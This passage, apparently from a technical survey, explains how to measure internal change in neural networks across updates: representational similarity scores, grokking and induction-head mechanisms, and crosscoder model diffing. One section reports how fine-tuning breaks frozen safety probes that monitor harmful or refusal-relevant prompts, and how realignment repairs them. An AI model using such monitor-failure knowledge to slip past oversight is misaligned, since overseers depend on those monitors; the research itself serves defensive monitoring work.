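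PWCCA failed their first check of specificity. They compared copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed, and by PWCCA the seventh layers of two copies were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own network. CKA did better, and Procrustes fell in between. For sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and measured how well a simple classifier could still read the sentiment of a sentence from what was left. It started at 80%, with chance at 50%. They counted a deletion as detectable once the distance exceeded the distance between two networks with different seeds:

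| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

This is the deletion example in a real network. The threshold comes from separately trained networks, so it is demanding for anyone who tracks updates. A developer who used a noise floor from repeated updates would probably detect smaller losses than these.

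Ding and colleagues then checked how well each distance tracked differences in performance across families of networks. When the networks differed in which components they had lost, the rank correlation was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. When they compared different layers and seeds on a question-answering task, it was 0.88 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.76 for PWCCA. Procrustes was a close second in both tests.

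Their most interesting result for the behavioural challenge came from 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds. The copies scored about the same on ordinary data, but their accuracy on a set of sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances computed from ordinary sentences alone correlated with these differences, at 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. So the geometry contained information about a failure that the usual score did not reveal. However, the method measured distance from the copy that did best on the difficult sentences, and identifying that copy requires running the stress test. Ding and colleagues also did not check whether item-level results on ordinary data would have predicted the failures equally well. When the pretraining seeds varied too, all the measures correlated only weakly with performance differences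 on two other stress tests, at between 0.03 and 0.24.

CKA can also change a lot when the network's function does not change at all. Murphy and colleagues describe work by Davari and co-workers (2022, 2023) showing that CKA is sensitive to moving a subset of the inputs, and that a targeted manipulation can change the score arbitrarily without changing how the network behaves. For example, suppose the original four-input layer gains a third unit that outputs 3 for the first two inputs and 0 for the other two, and the next layer gives this unit a weight of zero. The network's outputs stay exactly the same, but CKA with the old layer falls to √(8/(8 + 3⁴)), or about 0.30. If the unit outputs 10 instead of 3, CKA falls to 0.03. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) similarly reports that enough irrelevant noise can push CKA between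 otherwise identical representations close to zero when there are many inputs.

There are other measures besides these four. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for representational similarity measures, includes a version of Procrustes that allows only reorderings of the units and another that accounts for overall size. These stricter versions may suit successive checkpoints better than separately trained networks. Units seldom change places during one run, so a rotation of the whole layer would be a real change worth detecting.

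### Bias from few inputs or few units

All these scores are estimates, and with few inputs the standard formula for CKA can give a high score to unrelated layers. Murphy and colleagues quote an approximation for two matrices of independent random numbers. If both have P columns and N rows, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1).

For a layer of 4,096 units, this gives 0.98 with 100 inputs, 0.80 with 1,000 and 0.29 with 10,000, although the true similarity is zero. The inflation is probably smaller in practice, because trained layers usually concentrate their variance in fewer directions than random numbers do. Still, a CKA of 0.95 from a few hundred prompts is weak evidence that a wide layer has stayed the same.

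Most of the inflation comes from the diagonal of each table, which holds each input's similarity to itself. The debiased version of CKA leaves out the diagonal and makes some smaller adjustments, and its values can range from −1 to 1. Murphy and colleagues tested both versions on random matrices with 10 to 250,000 columns. The standard score rose with the number of columns, while the debiased score stayed near zero. They also compared image classifiers with human brain recordings, then shuffled the recordings so they no longer matched the images. The debiased score fell to zero, as it should, but the standard score barely changed. Anyone comparing checkpoints can run the same control by shuffling the inputs for one checkpoint.

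Sampling too few units causes the opposite error. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show that when researchers record separate samples of units from two systems, a CKA estimate that corrects only for the limited sample of inputs is too low. The error grows with the number of directions that the representation effectively uses. With 300 such directions and 200 sampled units from each system, their formula gives an estimate of about 0.40 when the true CKA is 1. Their own estimator corrects for the sampling of both inputs and units, but the ratio and square root in CKA still leave a slight bias. The problem is serious in neuroscience, where nobody can record every neuron. Developers can normally record a whole layer, so they face it mainly when storage is limited.

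Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator, and neither does the squared Procrustes distance. They study a close relative that does have one. The squared centred kernel distance (CKD) is

CKD² = ⟨k, k⟩ + ⟨h, h⟩ − 2⟨k, h⟩,

where k and h are the two centred similarity functions and ⟨k, h⟩ is the average product of their values over pairs of inputs. CKA divides the last of these averages by the square root of the product of the other two, and CKD combines them by addition and subtraction, which is why the errors in the separate estimates do not produce a bias. The variance of the estimate shrinks as the numbers of inputs and units grow, at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are. Xiong and colleagues recommend sampling roughly as many inputs as units, because adding only one of them eventually stops helping.

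CKD also lets a researcher place many systems as points in an ordinary space. After a small correction for sampling errors, the distances between the points match the estimated distances exactly. Xiong and colleagues did this with brain areas and trained networks, and the same procedure would turn a run of checkpoints into a path. However, they warn that the usual bootstrap (recomputing the distance on random resamples of the data) is unreliable for almost identical checkpoints, and they recommend other methods, such as a permutation test.

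A better estimate does not change what the measure gives weight to. In the deletion example, the squared distance between the two tables is 4, while the squared size of the old table is 40,004, so the large axis dominates CKD just as it dominates CKA. CKD also depends on overall scale. If an update makes every activation 10% larger, each dot product grows by 21% and CKD registers a change, while CKA stays at 1. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they do not claim CKD is better than other measures.

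### Replies and practice

Defenders of the geometric view can answer some of these objections. The three-unit construction is artificial, and ordinary training may rarely produce anything like it. On real data, the measures often agree broadly. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found a correlation of 0.91 between RSA and CKA scores across brain regions, although CKA favoured the dominant components. Geometry is also directly linked to function. Xiong and colleagues cite a result by Harvey and co-workers that CKD equals the average difference, over random tasks, between the signals that linear decoders would extract from the two representations. But a user cares about particular tasks, which may depend on a direction that matters little to the average.

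Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task with little spare capacity, and adjacent layers match up to a linear map, then the individual units that the task uses must match too. They conclude that the choice of measure makes little difference for hard tasks. Their theory counts a unit as used only if the task engages its nonlinearity and the next layer gives the unit some weight. Variance does not measure whether a unit is used in this sense. However, the theorem is most informative about networks with few idle units. A large model that has gone through many updates may have many idle units, and in the construction above a single one lowered CKA to 0.30.

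There is also evidence that geometric measures can be useful. Kornblith and colleagues built an image classifier eight times as deep as their basic one and used CKA to compare its layers. More than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's. When classifiers were trained on successive layers, accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. This second test was needed to show that the similar layers were adding almost nothing.

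A developer who updates a model should therefore use geometry to decide where to look. They should compute both debiased CKA and Procrustes distance on the same reference inputs and compare each with the noise floor. Xiong and colleagues also favour using several measures together. Listing the variance along each principal component also helps, because losing a small component will hardly affect either score. If a score falls, the developer can use the similarity tables, in which each row belongs to one input, to find which inputs moved, and then test the model's behaviour on inputs of that kind. The ordinary tests are still necessary even if the score stays at 0.999.

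## Following a known mechanism through training

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how networks compute their outputs. They start with how later layers use a representation, which a similarity score does not measure. They treat a network's structure as the computation it carries out, so they consider the network changed if it reaches its answers in a different way or with different components. To measure such change, they identify the components that carry out a task, then track them across checkpoints.

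### Removing a component

Their basic tool is ablation, which means removing a component and measuring the effect. A researcher sets the component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and runs the test again. Network A from the first section computes 3·ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(−2x). Removing its second unit lowers the output for x = −1 from 8 to 0 but leaves the output for x = 2 at 6, because the unit affects the output only for negative inputs. Removing the matching unit from Network B has the same effect, although the weights differ. Removing the idle unit that lowered CKA to 0.30 in the previous section has no effect.

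*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a complementary test called activation patching. The researcher runs a model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and stores one component's activations, then inserts them into the same component while the model processes a sentence about the Colosseum. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component has a causal role in recalling the location. Both tests are stricter than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

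Removing almost anything from a network can do some damage, so careful researchers also ablate randomly chosen components of the same kind for comparison. An ablation result applies only to the checkpoint and inputs they tested.

### A network that adds by rotating

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly improves on them. Power and co-workers reported it in 2022. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside one such network. Their study is still the most complete example of following a mechanism through training.

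Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible ordered pairs of numbers. The network had four attention heads, which bring information about the two numbers to the position where the network answers, followed by 512 ReLU units. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Each step used all the training pairs, so one step was one epoch (a full pass through the training data). Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

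The trained network represents a number a as a point on a circle, at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency: counting from 0 to 113 takes the point around the circle k times. The numbers 150 and 37 land on the same point because they differ by 113, which is exactly k full turns, so adding two angles takes care of the remainder automatically. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using the identity

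cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Its output layer then gives each possible answer c a score, or logit, made up of terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)). Each term is largest when c is the right answer.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 is 112/113 of a full turn from the right answer, so it scores 0.998 while the right answer scores 1. Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores only about 1.4.

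The finished network relies on these five frequencies, called the key frequencies, out of 56 possible ones. Ablation supports this account. Removing any key frequency from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.

### Two losses that move while the test loss is flat

Nanda and colleagues based two progress measures on these ablations. Progress measures are quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in performance. For each possible answer, the logits form a 113 × 113 grid with one entry per pair of inputs. A Fourier transform rewrites this grid as a sum of waves. The researchers remove a frequency by leaving its waves out of this sum.

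Restricted loss is the loss after removing all but the five key frequencies. This leaves only a constant and 20 waves, four for each key frequency, so it measures how well the network would do with the rotation mechanism alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. A memorised solution should be spread over many frequencies, so removing these five should hardly affect it, whereas the rotation mechanism cannot work without them.

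| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat and low | low |
| Test loss | high | flat and high | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |

In the middle phase, the ordinary losses are flat for 8,000 epochs, but the network increasingly answers the training pairs by rotation instead of from memory. Its test performance stays poor because the memorised solution is still there. Weight decay then removes the memorised solution, since the rotation mechanism solves the task with smaller weights, and the test loss drops only then. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, these networks did not grok. The sudden improvement also can't come from pass-or-fail scoring, because the test loss is continuous.

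Both measures use only the logits, which are outputs, so anyone with the logits for every pair could calculate them as a behavioural test if they knew which frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues found those frequencies by studying the weights and activations.

### Hidden progress in parity learning

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman et al., 2022) had already reported a similar pattern in a different task. The input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k. A guess that gets all but one of the bits right is uncorrelated with the label, so accuracy doesn't show that the guess is close. In most of the networks, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly, as if training were a random search that had finally found the right bits.

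Several observations are evidence that the runs did not succeed by luck. None of a million runs succeeded very early, as some would have if training were a random search. How long a run took depended mainly on its starting weights and much less on which examples it saw. Barak and colleagues then measured the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, max|wₜ − w₀|. It grew steadily during the plateau, and it behaved differently when they trained on random labels.

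Barak and colleagues also explain where the progress comes from. Suppose the first two of five bits determine the label, and a single ReLU unit starts with all its weights at 1. This unit cannot compute the label. Averaged over all inputs, the first training step raises the two relevant weights by 3/16 of the step size and lowers the other three by 1/16. The paper calls the underlying difference in size a Fourier gap. Because of this gap, training can gradually strengthen the weights on the relevant bits before the error starts to fall.

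They proved less than they observed. For ordinary two-layer ReLU networks, they proved that training succeeds with a special choice of starting weights and very large batches, on the order of nᵏ examples. With batches that large, the right bits stand out after a single step, so the theorem does not cover the long plateaus seen with small batches. Their only proof of a plateau is for an idealised network that multiplies k linear functions, each reading its own block of bits. Under continuous-time training, with k of at least 3 and large blocks, this network spends nearly all its training time above 49% error.

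### What later work changed

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the rotation mechanism to any finite group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. In the paper's account, networks represent each operation as a matrix and multiply the matrices, and rotation is the special case for modular addition. Each group has several kinds of matrix, which correspond to the frequencies in modular addition. How many kinds a network learned, and in what order, varied with the random seed. In the paper's main network, one kind appeared around epoch 250 and another around epoch 50,000.

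*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute over whether networks share one mechanism even for a single task. Zhong and co-workers found networks that average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. They called this mechanism the "pizza" and Nanda's the "clock", and some networks contained both. Stander and co-workers retrained networks on reorderings under the same conditions as Chughtai and colleagues but found a different mechanism.

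McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one procedure. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network combines these sets. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. If they are right, whether a switch from clock to pizza counts as structural change depends on how abstractly a researcher describes the mechanism.

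The most recent revision, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), concerns how the frequencies arise. In the two-layer networks it studied, each unit starts with a random mixture of frequencies, which then compete. The frequency that wins usually starts out large, with its waves in the incoming and outgoing weights already nearly aligned. The paper proves this for small starting weights and a simplified activation function. It also divides grokking differently, into memorisation and two stages of generalisation. In the first stage of generalisation, the network keeps fitting the data while weight decay prunes the losing frequencies, and the test loss drops sharply. In the second, weight decay dominates and test accuracy slowly approaches 100%. The networks used every available frequency, so they would not have the split between key frequencies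 and the rest that restricted and excluded loss depend on. The paper instead tracked wave alignment and how strongly each unit concentrated on one frequency.

### Explaining a transition is easier than forecasting it

Nanda and colleagues took the five key frequencies from the finished network and applied them to its earlier checkpoints. Someone watching the run at epoch 5,000 would not have known which five to use, and the frequencies from another run would probably have been wrong. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when the transition would happen.

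One of their measures, the Gini coefficient, needs no list of frequencies because it records how unevenly the weights are spread over all frequencies. But it rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already dropping. The result from He and colleagues comes closer to a forecast, since the starting weights largely determine which frequency each unit will learn, but it doesn't predict when the whole network will generalise.

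All these measures also depend on knowing that waves are the right way to describe the network. Barak and colleagues' measure of weight movement doesn't need the finished solution, but they chose it because their theory of parity learning suggested it. Some researchers therefore look for quantities that require no known mechanism, such as the local learning coefficient (LLC), which a later section covers. The explanations are still valuable because they show that a flat test loss can hide a large reorganisation and identify weight decay as something a developer could adjust.

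### Induction heads in language models

The best-studied mechanism in language models is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, the head attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. The induction head usually works with a head in an earlier layer that records, for each token, which token came before it.

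In 2022, Olsson and co-workers studied the formation of induction heads in 34 models. As Kendiukhov summarises the results, every model with more than one layer went through an abrupt change. Before it, using earlier text reduced a model's loss by less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss), and afterwards by about 0.4. Barez and colleagues explain that ablating the finished heads shows only that the final checkpoint needs them, not that their formation caused the improvement. To test the cause, Olsson and co-workers changed the architecture so that the whole mechanism could form within one layer. The improvement then appeared in one-layer models, where it otherwise never does, and came earlier in deeper models.

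Unlike restricted loss, a test for induction heads works on any checkpoint without reference to the final one. The tester gives the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and measures how much attention each head pays, from a token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, used this score to date the transition under different training settings. They fitted the formula

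N ≈ 574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38,

where N is the number of training tokens before induction heads emerge, B is the number of sequences in each batch and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 and about 410 million for batches of 512. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of .986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

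This is a real forecast, but it uses two training settings and no internal measurement. Studying the mechanism helped Aoyama and colleagues identify which event to date, but not predict when it would happen. They also compared the attention score with behaviour. In the run they show, the score rose slightly before the model's accuracy at completing repeated patterns, but at about the same time as the correct token's average rank among the model's predictions improved. Most of the score's lead over behaviour therefore disappears with a finer behavioural measure.

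*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) follows the heads for longer, using public checkpoints of three models with about a billion active parameters (Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE). Induction heads appeared within roughly the first 2% of training, but the heads that first passed the test were mostly not the final ones. The overlap between the two groups, measured as the number of heads in both divided by the number in either, was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads put 165 and 156 times as much attention on the right token as on an average one. By the end of training, these ratios had fallen to 3 and 1. Tracing the final heads backwards would have missed these two.

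Xu used ablation to check whether the heads that dropped out had stopped contributing. In Pythia, removing three of them early in training lowered accuracy on the repeated-pattern task by 10.2 percentage points, while removing them at the end made no more difference than removing random heads. They had become attention sinks, heads that attend mostly to the first token whatever the text. One of OLMoE's two strongest early heads had instead switched to finding earlier copies of the current token, which is another step of the same mechanism. Removing it at the end still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, so the attention test had missed a head that still contributed. That drop is large relative to final accuracy, which was only about 4 to 5% on this artificial task.

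Xu also tried a more general signal, the number of directions a head's output uses. In Pythia's strongest induction head, this number jumped at about 0.5 billion tokens, while the induction pattern passed the threshold only at the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint. In all ten final induction heads examined, the number had risen by the time the pattern passed the threshold. But other kinds of head also score highly on this signal, so a rise does not show which ability is forming.

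These results come from one training run and at most ten checkpoints per model. OLMoE's first public checkpoint already contains induction heads, and Aoyama and colleagues judged Pythia to be the only public model family with checkpoints early enough to show them forming. Kendiukhov describes work on a less artificial case, in which models learn new facts during continued pretraining. The circuit for a new fact changes quickly at first, then its connections settle while the weights within it continue to improve.

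The work involved also limits the method. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual analysis for one small network and one task, and they considered automation necessary for anything larger. Xu's test is automatic, but it recognises only six attention patterns. If an update changed something else, a developer would first have to find out what to look for.

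## Finding what changed between two versions of a model

A developer comparing two checkpoints usually doesn't know which mechanism to look for. Linear probes and crosscoders don't require that knowledge. To train a linear probe, the researcher has to choose a property, such as whether a request is harmful, but need not know how the model computes it. A crosscoder doesn't even require choosing a property in advance. It learns a list of features from the activations of both models, and the researcher then looks for features that are much stronger in one model than in the other.

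### Linear probes

To train a linear probe, a researcher takes labelled examples, say 500 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, runs them through the model and records one layer's activations. The probe gives each list of activations a the score

s = w·a + b.

Training the probe adjusts its weights w and constant b so that harmful prompts score high and harmless ones score low. The model's own weights don't change. The researcher then tests the probe on prompts that weren't in its training data.

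The usual measure of success is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 doubles the share of pairs that the probe ranks incorrectly, from 5% to 10%.

A high AUC shows that a linear rule can predict the label from that layer, but the rule may rely on something that merely accompanies the property. For example, if the harmful prompts in the collection are longer than the others, the probe may be measuring length. The model also may not use what the probe finds. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give the example of a model that screens résumés. A probe would find an applicant's gender in the activations if the model represents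 it, whether or not the model bases its decision on it. To learn whether the model relies on gender, the researcher needs a causal test such as ablation.

### Gone, or only moved

Developers who use probes as safety monitors typically train them once and then leave them alone while the model changes. Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 outputs 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Unit 2 outputs 1 for medical prompts and −1 for all others, and harmful prompts are equally common in both groups. A probe that uses only unit 1 has an AUC of 1. One update makes the units exchange roles, and another makes unit 1 output 0 for every prompt:

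| Update | AUC of the frozen probe | AUC of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Units exchange roles | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unit 1 always outputs 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The frozen probe fails equally badly after both updates. To tell them apart, the researcher refits the probe by training a new one on the updated model's activations. If the new probe works, the information has only moved. This case is the internal counterpart of the "spurious forgetting" from the first section, where a model's score drops more than its knowledge does.

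Refitting a probe can mislead, because the new probe may succeed by using a different cue from the old one, or fail although the information is still there. If unit 1 now outputs either 1 or −1 at random for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, no linear probe on that unit can fully separate the two kinds of prompt, but a threshold on the square of its activation can. In image models, Fel and colleagues removed the linear trace of a concept and could still recover the concept with a probe that used squares and products of activations. A failed linear refit therefore shows that the information is no longer linearly readable at that layer, not that the network has lost it.

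### Safety probes after twelve kinds of update

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measures how often ordinary updates break frozen probes. This single-author preprint covers two small open models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). Duan trained probes for four properties: whether a prompt is harmful, whether it contains personal information, whether it describes a high-stakes situation, and whether it is really unsafe or only resembles an unsafe request (the refusal probe).

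The updates were of two broad types, quantization and fine-tuning. Quantization is the form of compression introduced in the section on behavioural tests. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so a group of weights that originally had thousands of different values now shares 16.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning. The developer keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

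W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, which Duan used, B and A together contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. The developer can keep BA separate while the model runs or merge it into W. QLoRA trains the same kind of add-on for a model already quantized to 4 bits.

Each combination of model, property, update, layer and random seed was one cell. With six layers and five seeds, there were 2,520 cells. Some combinations were missing because three of the quantization methods were available only for Qwen. Before the main run, Duan defined a large fall as a drop in AUC of at least 0.05 and an unusable probe as one with an AUC below 0.70.

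| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large falls | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
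| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in weights and not from how the developer runs the model. Duan suggests that quantization doesn't damage the probes because the designers of quantization methods try to preserve the model's function, whereas nothing in fine-tuning keeps the internal directions from changing. But a stable probe does not mean stable answers, since Dutta and colleagues counted answers that flipped after compression.

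Large falls occurred in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. These rates include the quantized models, where large falls were rare. Duan counted 360 large falls among the personal information probes, and quantization caused only 16 across all four properties, so at least 82% of the personal information cells for fine-tuned models had a large fall.

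Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to remove personal information from text, which may explain part of the privacy result. Duan also suggests that such a narrow property may occupy directions with little variance, which fine-tuning easily displaces. If so, a similarity score such as CKA could miss the change. However, retraining a behaviour does not always break its probe, as the refusal probes were comparatively stable even after fine-tuning on safety behaviour.

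AUC is itself an average over thresholds, so it can understate how much worse a monitor has become for its operator. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless prompts cares how many harmful prompts the probe still catches at that threshold. For the high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUC was only 0.014, but the median fall in this catch rate was 11.7 percentage points. The estimate is rough because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so the 1% threshold depends on one or two of them.

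The study has fewer independent results than its number of cells suggests. The five probes for each combination shared most of their training examples, and the merged and separate versions of LoRA were nearly the same model. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only three LoRA add-ons and one QLoRA add-on for each of two models. Duan trained three versions of the safety add-on with different seeds and found similar damage, but calculated the confidence intervals as if the cells were independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The high-stakes prompts were also synthetic. The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to hold despite these limitations, and it appeared in both models, but the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

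### Moving the probe back into place

Duan refitted probes in 42 cells, and the median refitted probe recovered 98% of the lost performance. So in most of these cases the information had moved, which is a form of representational drift (discussed in a later section).

Duan also tried a repair that, unlike refitting, needs no labelled examples. The researcher runs the same prompts through the old and new models and finds the matrix A that best maps the new activations to the old ones. (This A is unrelated to the A in LoRA.) The frozen probe then scores Aa′ instead of the new activations a′. In the two-unit example, if the units exchange roles, the best map swaps them back, but no map can restore the distinction lost when unit 1 always outputs 0.

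The reason this works as a test as well as a repair is that

w·(Aa′) + b = (Aᵀw)·a′ + b.

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the new activations, with weights Aᵀw. So if the repair succeeds, the property must still be linearly readable in the updated model.

In a separate grid of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A cell counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUC or rose above 0.70. This rule was lenient, but typical results were much better than it required. Realigned privacy probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Scores were much worse when Duan shuffled the pairs of activations or used a random rotation instead, so the map captured a real correspondence between the two models.

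Duan also trained a predictor to identify which probes would fail after an update. It used information available beforehand, such as the layer, the type of update and the distance between the probe's two classes. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, the share of large drops in performance found using the predictor was up to 38 percentage points higher than with simpler selection methods. For a language model missing from its training data, however, the predictor's rank correlation with the actual drops was 0.67, barely above the 0.64 from a lookup table of past averages. Rechecking every probe after fine-tuning is safer, and Duan recommends it as the default.

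### One dictionary for two models

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so researchers need a general list of features to find changes they didn't anticipate. Networks appear to represent more features than they have units by giving the features overlapping directions, an idea known as superposition. Individual units therefore can't serve as the list, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things.

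Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to separate these features. Each learns a large dictionary of directions, so that a weighted sum of a few entries approximates the layer's activations for any given input. Researchers work out what an entry responds to by reading the texts that activate it most. But dictionaries trained separately on two checkpoints may divide the same activations differently, which makes their entries hard to match.

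Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training one dictionary on several layers or models at once. They work at the AI company Anthropic, and "model diffing" is their term for comparing models through their internals, after the "diff" tool that programmers use to compare versions of a file. Suppose an old and a new model produce the activations a₁ and a₂ for the same text. The crosscoder computes one set of feature strengths,

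f = ReLU(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + b),

and reconstructs each model's activations from them:

â₁ = Σ fᵢuᵢ + c₁

â₂ = Σ fᵢvᵢ + c₂.

Here E₁ and E₂ are learned matrices, b, c₁ and c₂ are learned constants, and uᵢ and vᵢ are the directions of feature i in the old and new models. Both models share the strength fᵢ, so a crosscoder treats a feature as the same if it responds to the same inputs, even if its direction has changed, whereas a frozen probe keeps using the same direction.

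Training minimises

‖a₁ − â₁‖² + ‖a₂ − â₂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖).

The first two terms measure the reconstruction errors. The last term, an L1 penalty, keeps most features switched off for any given input, and λ sets its strength. The penalty includes the lengths of the directions because training could otherwise avoid it by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening the directions to compensate, without switching any features off.

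The researcher then compares the two lengths, called decoder norms, usually through the ratio

r = ‖vᵢ‖ / (‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖).

A feature with a value near 0.5 is shared by both models, one with a value near 1 is specific to the new model, and one with a value near 0 is specific to the old model. Lindsey and colleagues called this work preliminary and said it produced many features they did not understand. A later Anthropic update, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reported that features specific to one model are hard to interpret because they tend to be active on many inputs and to respond to several unrelated things.

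### Features that only look new

A feature can exist in the old model even if it has zero length in that model's column of the dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced this to the L1 penalty in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* and described two ways it happens.

One of these problems, called complete shrinkage, can make a feature that fine-tuning only strengthened look as if fine-tuning created it. Suppose a feature always fires with strength 1, and its true length is 1 in the new model and 0.2 in the old one. For each model, training picks the length x that minimises (s − x)² + λx, where s is the true length. The solution is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the learned length is 0.8 for the new model and 0 for the old one. The ratio r is then exactly 1, as it would be for a feature that exists only in the new model.

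In latent decoupling, the dictionary splits a shared feature into two entries, one for each model. A single shared entry with length 1 in both models adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty each time it fires. The pair also adds 2 if both entries fire on the same inputs. Because the loss is the same either way, training doesn't favor the shared entry, and it can appear to the researcher that one feature vanished and another appeared. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

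A test called latent scaling can detect both problems. For a feature that seems to belong only to the new model, it calculates the amount, β, of the feature's direction that best explains each model's activations. If β is close to zero for the old model, the feature is specific to the new one. If β is about equal for the two models, the feature is present in both. Repeating the test on the reconstruction and on the error shows which problem occurred.

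They applied it to Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, before and after training for chat. A crosscoder with the L1 penalty labelled 3,176 features as belonging only to the chat model, and most of them failed the test. They then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on length and keeps only the most active features in each batch of text. Without the penalty, nothing pushes small lengths to zero, and a split feature takes up two of the limited places instead of one. This crosscoder also labelled some features as chat-only, and most of those passed. They responded to things like false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and particular kinds of request that the model refuses.

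Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features mattered for behaviour. They added chat-only features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's. They measured this at the start of each reply, where the two models differ most. The half of the BatchTopK features with the most extreme length ratios closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed only 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the important features.

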